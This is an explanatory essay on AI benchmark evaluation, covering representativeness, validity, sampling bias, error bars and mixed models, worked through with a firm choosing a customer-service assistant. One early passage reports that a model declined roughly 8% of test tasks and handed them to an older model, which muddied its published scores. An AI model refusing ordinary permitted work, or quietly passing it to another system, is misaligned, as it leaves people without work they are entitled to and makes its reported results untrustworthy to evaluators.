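# Representativeness, validity and missing standards in AI evaluation

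## From a benchmark score to a claim about use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. In MNIST, a classic benchmark from 1998, the items are small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and the score is the share of digits the system names correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put current methods at about 99.87%, which makes the test too easy to be of much further use. Benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, work the same way with harder items, such as exam questions, programming jobs or customer service. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model uses software tools to help a telephone company's customers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis includes that benchmark in the index it uses to rank models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education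 company DeepLearning.AI.

A benchmark score depends on both the test items and the evaluation protocol, which covers every choice the tester makes in running the test, including prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts and scoring. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, declined some test tasks and passed them to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how two testing firms handled this. Artificial Analysis, which observed it on roughly 8% of tasks, included the older model's answers and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the older model's answers and one that counted the refusals instead.

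Developers run benchmarks on their own products and advertise the results. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch page for that model, has a table comparing it with competitors. Research groups build new tests. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* (2026) discusses MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks that Epoch made with METR, another evaluation group. Governments run tests too. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a program that tests volunteers' models on data it keeps private, so that nobody can train on the data. Organizations that only want to use a model also run benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) offers draft guidance for them, as well as for developers and outside evaluators.

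The decisions based on these scores vary widely in importance. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), researchers use evaluations to track progress and to show that a new method beats an old one. Businesses use them to judge whether a system can take over a particular task, and developers and regulators use them to judge whether it is safe to release. Some of these uses are now written into law. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as a model "with systemic risk", which brings extra obligations, if it has "high impact capabilities", and the article lists benchmarks as one way to establish this.

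### Four premises behind one number

Suppose a firm wants an assistant to answer customers' requests, such as where a parcel is, why they were charged twice, or whether they can still return an item. One model on the market scores 90.8% on a customer-service benchmark of 1,000 items. Someone at the firm concludes from this score that the model will handle about 91% of the firm's requests.

The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the 908 right answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I. Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, I for the inference someone wants to draw, and A for the additional assumptions without which the inference does not go through. For the firm, A comes to four premises:

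1. The tested cases represent the cases that the assistant will meet in use.
2. The score is an accurate and stable estimate of performance beyond the 1,000 items tested.
3. The test measures the ability in its name.
4. Performance under test conditions carries over to use.

The first issue is representation. A claim's target population is the set of cases it covers, which for the firm is all the requests its customers will send. Suppose the benchmark contains 800 routine questions and 200 billing disputes, and the model gets 776 of the routine questions right (97%) but only 132 of the disputes (66%), for a total of 908 out of 1,000 (90.8%). If half of the firm's own requests are disputes, the same model will handle about 81.5% of all its requests correctly. The two figures differ only because the benchmark has a different mix of cases from the firm's inbox.

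The premise about accuracy and stability concerns a shorter step, from the 1,000 items to the task domain. The task domain is the full set of possible items that the benchmark's items can be treated as a sample of, for instance every support question its makers could have written to the same specification. The model's empirical error is its error on the benchmark's items, 92 wrong out of 1,000. The quantity of interest is its expected error, the average over the whole domain. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error: the items are independent of the model (for example, its developer has not trained it on them), they are independent random draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. Even a perfect estimate of the expected error applies only to the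 task domain, and the firm's customers may send questions that fall outside it.

A benchmark's name usually refers to the construct its makers want to measure, an ability or property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or, in this case, skill at customer service. If each item asks the model to pick the best of four possible replies, a model could score well by ruling out three clumsy ones, but with real customers it would have to write the reply itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which can be measured directly. One criterion would be the share of requests that the assistant closes without the customer writing back within a week. The firm could compare that figure with the benchmark score without having to define customer-service skill. Before deployment, though, it has no such figure for this model,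 so it has to rely on the construct.

The last premise is that the model was tested under the conditions in which it will be used. The benchmark may present each request as one tidy message with the order number included. Real customers forget the order number, reply "no, the other one", and come back two days later. The tester may also have allowed the model long reasoning and several attempts, while the firm plans to run it once on a cheap setting. So the conditions can differ even if the mix of requests is right. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members including the European Union, uses a customer-facing application as its example. It recommends that prompt format, interaction style and task complexity in that case approximate real-world usage.

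Strong support for one premise does not make up for weak support for another. Even a large, error-free test is inadequate if it contains the wrong requests. Separate evidence for each step is not always enough either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what warrants joining two well-supported claims. For example, the firm might have one study showing that the score reflects support skill in written English and another showing that support skill predicts caller satisfaction at a Spanish telephone desk. Both studies could be sound without together justifying a prediction about the firm's own chat service.

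### What the score has to support

How much of this the firm needs depends on what it wants to claim. The least demanding claim is that one system beats another. Suppose a rival model scores 86.0% on the same benchmark. If the firm's requests are harder than the test and lower both models' scores by ten points, the forecast of 91% is wrong, but the choice between the two models is still right. A comparison can hold under any distortion that affects both models equally, but not under one that favors a single model, as when only one developer has trained heavily on tasks resembling the test.

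A claim that the system performs at a given level has no such protection, because every error in the chain affects the number directly. If the firm gets 10,000 requests a month and relies on the 90.8% figure, it will keep enough staff for the 920 requests it expects the assistant to fail to handle. If the rate is actually 81.5%, there will be 1,850, about twice as many.

To say that the system is safe enough, the firm needs to judge harm as well as measure the level of performance. Among those 920 failures, the assistant might admit 900 times that it does not know and wrongly pay out 20 refunds, or admit it 20 times and wrongly pay out 900. The benchmark would give both assistants the same score, and none of its 1,000 items helps decide whether 20 wrong refunds a month are tolerable. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from performance to decision as a further inference, which requires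 a decision rule that reflects what the outcomes are worth, is fair across subgroups and has no bad effects on the wider system.

People who work with benchmarks seem to know much of this already. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 researchers, product staff and policy analysts in the United States. All three groups were comfortable using scores to compare models. Academics generally thought public benchmarks suitable for following research progress, but people in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even those their own organizations had built for a specific task. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. The sample was small and recruited partly through professional networks, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The asymmetry still makes sense,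 because a firm has good reason to expect that a model that fails on tidy, simple requests will struggle with messy ones, but it cannot conclude from success on the tidy ones that the model will handle the messy ones.

Specialists in testing therefore define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Salaudeen and colleagues take this idea from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing. They give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. From this, someone might infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They consider the textbook claim reasonable and the expert claim weak, since human reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability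 and awareness of one's own thinking, for which olympiad scores provide little evidence. The textbook claim may be shakier than they allow, because the olympiad by convention stays with school topics and leaves out linear algebra. Still, anyone can check it by giving the system questions from a textbook, which would not be enough to check the claim about expert reasoning. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so calling a test "valid" is uninformative without saying for which claim.

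Some theorists disagree and hold that validity does belong to the test itself, which is valid if, for example, the ability being tested causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the correspondence account and regard the two accounts as complementary. The dispute matters little to a buyer, because a test that tracks a real ability still doesn't show whether that ability is enough for the job.

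### How the worry arose

Benchmarks began in the 1960s as measures of computer hardware performance that helped buyers choose among a growing range of machines. AI researchers were sharing test data at about the same time. Bill Highleyman, who wrote a thesis on recognizing handwritten characters in 1959, distributed a dataset by mail. But the field still relied mostly on promises of future results. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". After repeated disappointments of this sort, the US military research agency DARPA wanted a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the Common Task Framework, which DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. It combined a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and unseen data for scoring them. This allowed a fair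 comparison between systems, which was most of what DARPA needed to decide what to fund.

As results improved, researchers drew broader conclusions from benchmark scores. ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 classes, became the standard test of computer vision. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors on it by about 11 percentage points, and between 2010 and 2015 the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in the announcement of a 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt points out that the benchmarks worked even though practitioners put the test data on the internet for everyone to use, against the statistical rule that such data be locked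 away.

Doubts about what benchmark scores meant go back at least to the 1990s. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that error rates could differ substantially between closely related image benchmarks, which makes it hard to treat a score on any one of them as a measure of vision in general. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), is the best-known statement of the problem. Its title alludes to a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything and finds rooms full of oddly sorted things. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, a collection of language tasks) are similar collections. Their contents are finite and chosen partly for convenience, yet the field treats a high score as a milestone on the way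 to general ability. Raji and colleagues see this as a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct that people say it measures. They also object to companies that cite benchmark scores in their marketing as proof of how a product performs once deployed, which is the same inference the firm made about the 91%.

The complaint has held up. In 2025 Bean and colleagues documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks, and by then several groups, including Freiesleben and Zezulka, had begun to borrow the argument-based approach that Michael Kane developed for educational tests. Researchers disagree about how far the complaint reaches. *Compass and certificate* (Koyejo, 2026) argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks have different uses of scores in mind. Defenders value a compass, a score that shows developers which way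 to go, while critics attack a certificate, a score that shows outsiders a system is ready. Koyejo cites Raji and colleagues as the standard example of concluding that benchmarks are broken because scores are misused as certificates. That seems a little unfair, since their target is the claim to generality, and a benchmark for a modest, well-described task escapes most of their criticism. But the distinction is useful, and Koyejo is surely right that regulators have the hardest time. A product team can run a pilot before it commits, whereas a regulator often needs public evidence in advance, from companies with a strong incentive to train toward whatever test the rule mentions. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the benchmarks used to assess high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them, which is more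 than DARPA ever needed from its contests.

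## When test cases represent the cases met in use

The first reason the firm's forecast was wrong is that the benchmark contained the wrong mix of requests. It lacked what is usually called representativeness. The EU's AI Act requires the test data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", but people use the word in several senses, and a benchmark can be representative in one sense and not in another.

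### Four meanings of one word

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published the standard study of the term "representative" in a series of papers that began in 1979. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six uses of the term from the first papers, and *Statistics and language* counts nine across the whole series. Four of these uses matter for benchmarks.

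A sample may be a miniature of the population, with each kind of case in its true proportion. If half of the firm's requests are billing disputes, half of the items in a miniature are too. A sample may instead have coverage, meaning it contains at least one case of every relevant kind, in any proportion. Some writers call a case representative when it is typical, as a plain parcel inquiry might be. Others call cases representative when they were selected by a random procedure rather than by someone's choice.

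These meanings support different claims. The average score on a miniature estimates the success rate in use. If a sample only has coverage, its average score depends on how many items of each kind the makers happened to include, though the separate results for each kind may still be good evidence. A typical case shows what most requests look like, but not how much they vary. Random selection can by chance produce a sample that doesn't match use, such as one with too many disputes, but it allows a statistician to calculate how large such errors are likely to be.

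Kruskal and Mosteller also found writers who called something "representative" without supporting the claim. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give an example from a 2021 machine-learning conference, where the documentation for a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia described the set as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

Test cases cannot match the cases met in use in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find the ideal of such a match in the work of Anders Kiær, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiær compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents. Chasalow and Levy explain that this ideal is out of reach because nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for combinations of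 variables. There can also be too few cases to match these combinations. When researchers tried to balance the demographics of ImageNet, the photograph benchmark, they could do it for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images.

Someone therefore has to choose which characteristics matter. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* objects that the common definition, similarity to the target population, leaves this choice open. For benchmarks, a reasonable answer is that the test cases should match the cases in use in whatever affects performance. The firm can ignore its customers' surnames, but if the model tends to fail on requests without an order number, the firm has to consider whether requests include one. Nobody has a full list of such characteristics before testing the model, and the list may change with the next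 model.

### From a population to a set of items

A sample has to represent a particular population, so that population must be defined first. *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* repeats the statistician Leslie Kish's advice to define a population by content, units, extent and time. The firm might choose written customer requests (content), counted by conversation (units), from its British shop (extent), in the first half of next year (time). Each choice affects the result. If the firm counted messages instead of conversations, one customer who wrote twelve times would count as much as twelve customers who wrote once each.

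The firm cannot sample next year's requests, so it has to use a sampling frame, which is a list of cases it can draw from, such as last year's log. Any gap between the frame and the population affects every sample from that frame. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* forecast the wrong winner of the US presidential election from a frame of 10 million people, drawn mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The firm's log has gaps too, since it leaves out customers who telephoned and those who gave up before they found the contact form.

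Given a frame, the simplest method is random sampling, in which every request in the log has the same chance of selection. It guarantees a representative sample only on average, and Chasalow and Levy quote a statistician who remarked in 1939 that this is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". Stratified sampling reduces that risk. The firm sorts the log into types of request and draws at random within each type, so it decides how many disputes to include. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) compared stratified sampling with purposive selection and helped make random methods standard.

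Purposive or targeted selection means choosing cases because they match the population on known characteristics. A textbook example that Chasalow and Levy repeat is estimating the average length of people's right arms by measuring the right arms of people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths are closely correlated. A benchmark maker who matches requests on length and topic hopes that difficulty will match too, but that is much less certain. In convenience sampling, the maker takes what is at hand, such as old exam papers that come with an answer key, without trying to match the population.

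Test designers can draw on the records many organizations already keep of the cases they handle. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes test cases built from 50,000 medical on-call assessments. The researchers grouped similar assessments into clusters, wrote one case for each of 514 clusters, and weighted each case by the size of its cluster. The test therefore uses typical cases but reflects how often each kind occurs. The 514 clusters held 96.8% of the assessments, and dropping the rest hardly changed the distribution of triage recommendations. This suggests that the omission has little effect on average results, but the omitted assessments came from the smaller clusters, so a test of unusual patients would need to include them.

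Chasalow and Levy explain that Neyman also made representativeness a property of the method of sampling and estimation. On this account, a disproportionate sample can be good if the sampler knows each case's chance of selection. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) describe Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 correction, which weights each case in inverse proportion to that chance. If disputes were five times as likely as other requests to enter the sample, each dispute would count one fifth as much.

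### Reweighting the 90.8%

The firm can try something similar with a benchmark it did not design. Suppose it sorts the 1,000 items more finely than before, into three types of request, and counts how often each type appears in its own log.

| Type of request | Share of benchmark | Model's accuracy | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: look up a fact | 60% | 98% | 20% |
| B: apply a rule | 30% | 85% | 30% |
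| C: weigh conflicting accounts | 10% | 65% | 50% |

With the benchmark's shares the average is 0.6 × 98 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.1 × 65, or 90.8%. With the shares of real requests it is 0.2 × 98 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.5 × 65, or 77.6%.

The coarser split into routine questions and disputes gave a forecast of 81.5% from the same 908 right answers. Both calculations assume that, within each type, the model does as well on the firm's requests as on the benchmark's. This assumption can't hold for both groupings, because they give different forecasts for the same inbox, and it may hold for neither. Reweighting corrects the mix of types but not differences between the firm's requests and the benchmark's within a type.

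It also makes the estimate noisier, because half of the new figure depends on type C, for which the benchmark has only 100 items. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the result, rises from about 0.9 points to about 2.5.

A worse problem arises when the benchmark lacks a type of request. Suppose 20% of the firm's customers send a photograph of damaged goods, which no item in the benchmark includes, while the other 80% of requests keep the proportions in the table. Those other requests contribute 0.8 × 77.6, or 62.1 points. If the model fails on every photograph, its overall accuracy is 62.1%, and if it handles every photograph correctly, its accuracy is 82.1%. Reweighting cannot narrow this range, because the benchmark has no results for photographs. Testing the model on 100 photographs with known right answers would narrow it considerably. If the model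 got 70 of them right, its estimated overall accuracy would be 76.1%, and chance in those 100 results would add only about two points of uncertainty either way.

### What a slight preference does to a score

Often the bias has no such visible form. Someone chose clear requests over muddled ones, or left out those whose right answer was disputed, and nobody recorded it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the damage. Let *N* be the number of cases in the population and *n* the number in the sample. For a benchmark whose items come from the population, the identity reads:

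error = correlation between selection and correctness × standard deviation × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*)

The error is the model's accuracy on the sample minus its accuracy on the population. The correlation is between selection (1 if a case is in the sample, 0 if not) and correctness (1 if the model handles the case correctly, 0 if not), across all cases in the population. The standard deviation is that of correctness. The error equals the covariance of selection and correctness divided by the sampled share *f* = *n*/*N*. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of selection is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* gives the square root in the formula.

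Suppose a larger company has 1,000,000 requests and a benchmark of 1,000 of them. If the model would handle 80% of all the requests correctly, the standard deviation is 0.4. A correlation of only 0.005 then produces an error of 0.005 × 0.4 × √999, or about 6 percentage points, so the benchmark shows about 86% instead of 80%. The correlation is tiny mainly because almost no request is in the sample. It means that requests the model handles correctly were about 1.6 times as likely to be included, which is plausible if the person choosing them prefers clear cases. A random sample of 1,000 would typically miss by about 1.3 points, and a random sample of only 40 would typically miss by about as much as the biased 1,000.

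More items don't help if the same person keeps choosing them in the same way. With 10,000 requests, the score would still be about 86%, but the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 2.1 points to 0.7. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The main example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A comment in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion of the paradox, blames the error bars, which should reflect total error and not only random sampling error. That is correct, but the company can't calculate such error bars because the correlation in its own case is unknown.

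Meng notes that nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because every case in it was selected. Pollsters can work it out once the election results are in, but a company has to estimate it by scoring the model on a random draw from its log. Weighting often reduces the error, and *Probability vs. nonprobability sampling* (Kalton, 2023) describes how survey researchers calibrate samples of this kind to known population totals. But correct weights depend on each case's chance of selection, which nobody knows for found data. The identity also assumes that the grading is right, and it doesn't directly apply to items that experts wrote from scratch, because those items were never in the population.

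### Which work the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the mismatch between agent benchmarks and work across the US labor market. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software or other tools. The paper compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 occupations.

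The researchers built two classifications from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. One sorts work by domain, from 23 job families down to occupations and individual tasks. The other sorts it by skill, with 41 activities at the finest level, such as getting information. A language model, GPT-5, assigned each benchmark task to every category that fitted. The researchers then used official employment and salary figures to work out how much of the economy each category accounts for.

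GPT-5 read 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Because many benchmarks repeat nearly the same task, the researchers took tasks from the larger ones in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories. People then checked some of the labels. The main text reports two annotators, 90 tasks, and agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. An appendix instead describes three annotators, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. The two accounts conflict, but both put agreement at roughly nine labels in ten.

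Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%, even though the study classes at least 70% of the work in each of these fields as digital. The pattern for skills is similar. Getting information and working with computers dominate the benchmarks but represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, while dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, hardly appears. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since benchmark makers favor work that is easy to describe and check.

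The benchmarks do better at covering the categories of work than at representing them in proportion. Together they reach 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills, which corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professional work, has the best coverage for its size, with 220 tasks that reach 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills. GAIA, a test for general assistants, equals it on domains but reaches only 26.8% of skills. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, reaches 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills. These percentages are generous because a category counts as covered if even one task matches it.

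The broad finding seems sound, because the imbalance is too large for labeling errors to explain. The small shares are less certain, since 0.3% of the 19,179 examples in the domain count is fewer than 60. The researchers also reduced the set of tasks in a way that preserved variety, then used the remaining tasks to estimate proportions. This treats a sample chosen for coverage as if it were a miniature of the whole. Only 860 of ColBench's 20,020 tasks, for example, entered the analysis. Employment is also only one possible target population. A software company that wants a coding agent doesn't need benchmarks that cover legal work. The mismatch is a problem for anyone who treats an average over these benchmarks as the share of human work that agents can do.

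Similar gaps appear within a single field. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds items matching a described use in more than 20 benchmark suites. When they changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the number of available items fell sharply. A team that works in Go may therefore learn little from a good score for "programming". In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) add that a benchmark can cover the right topic but test the wrong task. Reviewing a grant from a folder of documents is different work from finding those documents in an archive, because somebody has already chosen the evidence in the folder.

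Another approach is to choose a few tasks that use the same skills as many jobs. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 tasks involving data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills are used in 287 computer-using occupations and in 71.9% of the daily tasks in them. Covering such widely used skills makes the 16 tasks a sensible choice for studying how agents work, but a success rate on them is not a success rate for 287 occupations, since a lawyer and an advertising copywriter both write but can fail at it in quite different ways.

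### Rare cases, open-ended use and changing use

The miniature is a poor general ideal because it is sometimes better to oversample small groups deliberately. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a US study of suicide attempts that included extra Black and Hispanic people and young adults, so that there would be enough of each to study, and then used weights to restore the national proportions. The firm would gain from the same approach. A benchmark of 1,000 items split equally among types A, B and C would give a raw score of 82.7%, which does not describe performance on any real inbox. Reweighted to the firm's requests, the score is 77.6% again, with a standard error of about 1.4 points instead of 2.5. Tests for rare harms need oversampling even more, because a random sample might contain no harmful cases.

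Oversampling difficult items is riskier. If the makers define difficulty by something they can also count in use, such as the number of documents a request involves, they can correct the distortion by weighting the items. But if they keep an item because existing models failed on it, selection depends directly on correctness, and Meng's correlation is negative by design. Nobody can say how common such items are in use, so the score cannot be converted into a success rate. It can still show whether new models succeed on items that earlier models failed.

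General-purpose systems raise a different difficulty, because a chatbot that people use for recipes, contracts and homework has no obvious target population. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to set up a congress representing all of humanity. Its members cannot decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the only adequate congress turns out to be the world itself. The chatbot's provider can still define a population, such as last month's conversations, and sample from it, but the result is an average over all users and may be far off for any one of them. A buyer would find it more useful to have separate results for each kind of task, with enough items in each, and to weight them using its own records. Any single overall score for a general-purpose system depends on somebody's choice of weights, even if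 the weights are just the number of items in each test.

The system itself may also change the mix of requests. Suppose that the firm receives 10,000 requests a month in the proportions 20/30/50, and that instant replies attract another 5,000 simple inquiries (type A). Overall accuracy rises from 77.6% to 84.4%. If instead the firm puts parcel tracking and similar facts on its website and type A disappears, accuracy falls to 72.5%. In all three cases the assistant fails on between 2,200 and 2,340 requests a month, so the firm needs about the same number of staff. Chasalow and Levy quote two epidemiologists who call representativeness "time- and place-specific". No sample from before the launch could have shown which way the mix would change, so the firm has to keep drawing samples afterward.

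### Tests that don't need to be representative

Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute among epidemiologists about representativeness. One side held that it is essential for opinion polls but "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". A scientist who wants to know how something works needs an informative comparison, and biologists have learned a great deal from fruit flies without assuming that they represent animals in general. Others defended the scientific value of describing populations.

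There is a strong case for testing AI on unrepresentative examples when the purpose is diagnosis. Suppose the firm takes 200 requests and writes each in two versions, one with the order number and one without. The model gets 190 right with the number and 120 without it. Half of these test messages lack an order number, which may be very different from the share in the firm's inbox, but the result shows that leaving it out causes failures on these requests. The firm can now have the assistant ask for the number. A random sample of the same size might have contained too few messages without order numbers for anyone to notice the problem, and those messages would have differed from the rest in other ways, making the cause harder to identify.

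Biologists use the phrase "model organism problem" for the danger of relying on the same convenient specimens for too long. Chasalow and Levy note that writers have applied the phrase to chess in AI research, and coding tasks may now play a similar role for agents. Diagnosing a fault also doesn't establish how much it matters. In the firm's test, accuracy fell by 35 points without the order number. If the effect is the same in use, overall accuracy falls by about two points when 5% of customers leave the number out, and by 14 points when 40% do.

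## How accurate and stable a score is

Suppose the firm now has a benchmark whose 1,000 items are a random sample of its own requests, and the model again gets 908 of them right. The score could still be inaccurate, because the sample might by chance contain easier requests than usual, or the model might have given lucky answers to items it often gets wrong.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is its expected accuracy over the task domain. Evaluators often treat the two as the same. The firm needs generalized accuracy, because its customers will send new requests rather than the same 1,000 again.

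Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error estimates. If the model gives the same answer every time it sees an item, its benchmark accuracy of 90.8% has no margin of error, because another run would produce the same 908 right answers. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because a different set of 1,000 items would have given a slightly different score.

The usual standard error for generalized accuracy, a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.908 × 0.092/1,000), or 0.91 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the firm can report 90.8% ± 1.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of items beside every score, which was not common practice at the time.

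Miller also splits the variance of the score into two sources, giving (*V* + *W*)/*n*, where *V* measures how much the chance of success differs from item to item and *W* measures how much the answers to a single item vary. Results from one run per item reflect both sources, so the ±1.8 already includes them. Only *W* matters for benchmark accuracy, so ±1.8 is usually too wide for that purpose.

The formula also needs a reasonably large benchmark. If a model gets 30 out of 30 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind them.)

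### Items that come in groups

In many benchmarks, the questions aren't independent. A benchmark may have ten questions about each of 100 customer scenarios, and a model that misreads a scenario will probably miss several of its questions. The within-group correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model gets either all or none of the questions in each group right.

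If items come in groups of equal size *m*, and items in the same group have correlation *r*, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 2.8. The margin of error grows by the square root of that factor, from ±1.8 to about ±3.0 points. The 1,000 items then contain about as much information as 357 independent ones.

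This correlation is realistic. MGSM, a school mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when treating the translations of each question as a group and 0.86 when ignoring the grouping, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. Accounting for groups tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, but raised it by a tenth for RACE-H, another reading test. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, expanded 60 original requests into 600 and adjusted its intervals accordingly.

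Sometimes there are too few groups for any adjustment to help much. The 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve software projects, and nearly half come from one of them, the web framework Django (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Someone who wants to know how a model does on Python projects in general therefore has only twelve projects to generalize from.

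Comparisons between models are more precise than separate scores suggest. The rival model from earlier scored 86.0%, 4.8 points lower. If the firm treats the scores as unrelated, the margin on that difference is ±2.8 points. But both models answered the same items, and models tend to get the same items wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the margin falls to ±2.0 points. Miller therefore recommends that evaluators analyze the difference item by item, which requires no extra testing.

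### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues want evaluators to consider the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method common in other fields. It describes how each answer came about instead of averaging the answers. In a simple version, every AI model has an ability, every item has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. On the usual statistical scale, an AI model with ability 2 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2 and an 88% chance on an item of difficulty 0.

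The word "mixed" means that the analysis combines fixed quantities, such as the abilities of the tested models, with quantities it treats as random draws, such as the difficulties of the items. The analysis uses the items it has to estimate how difficulty varies across the whole domain. It can then calculate the generalized accuracy, which is how well a model would do on new items from that domain.

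Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). The estimates of accuracy hardly changed, but the intervals did. As NIST's *New Report* explains, a simple average gives valid but wide intervals for generalized accuracy, repeated trials on each item make them narrower, and the GLMM makes them narrower still. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, there is evidence that one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but not enough to conclude that it is better at similar questions.

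The GLMM also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, they did well on some and badly on others, but were fairly consistent when they answered the same question again. The fallacy questions differed less from each other in difficulty, and the models' repeated answers were less consistent. In GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so those labels are a poor guide to which questions are hard for a language model.

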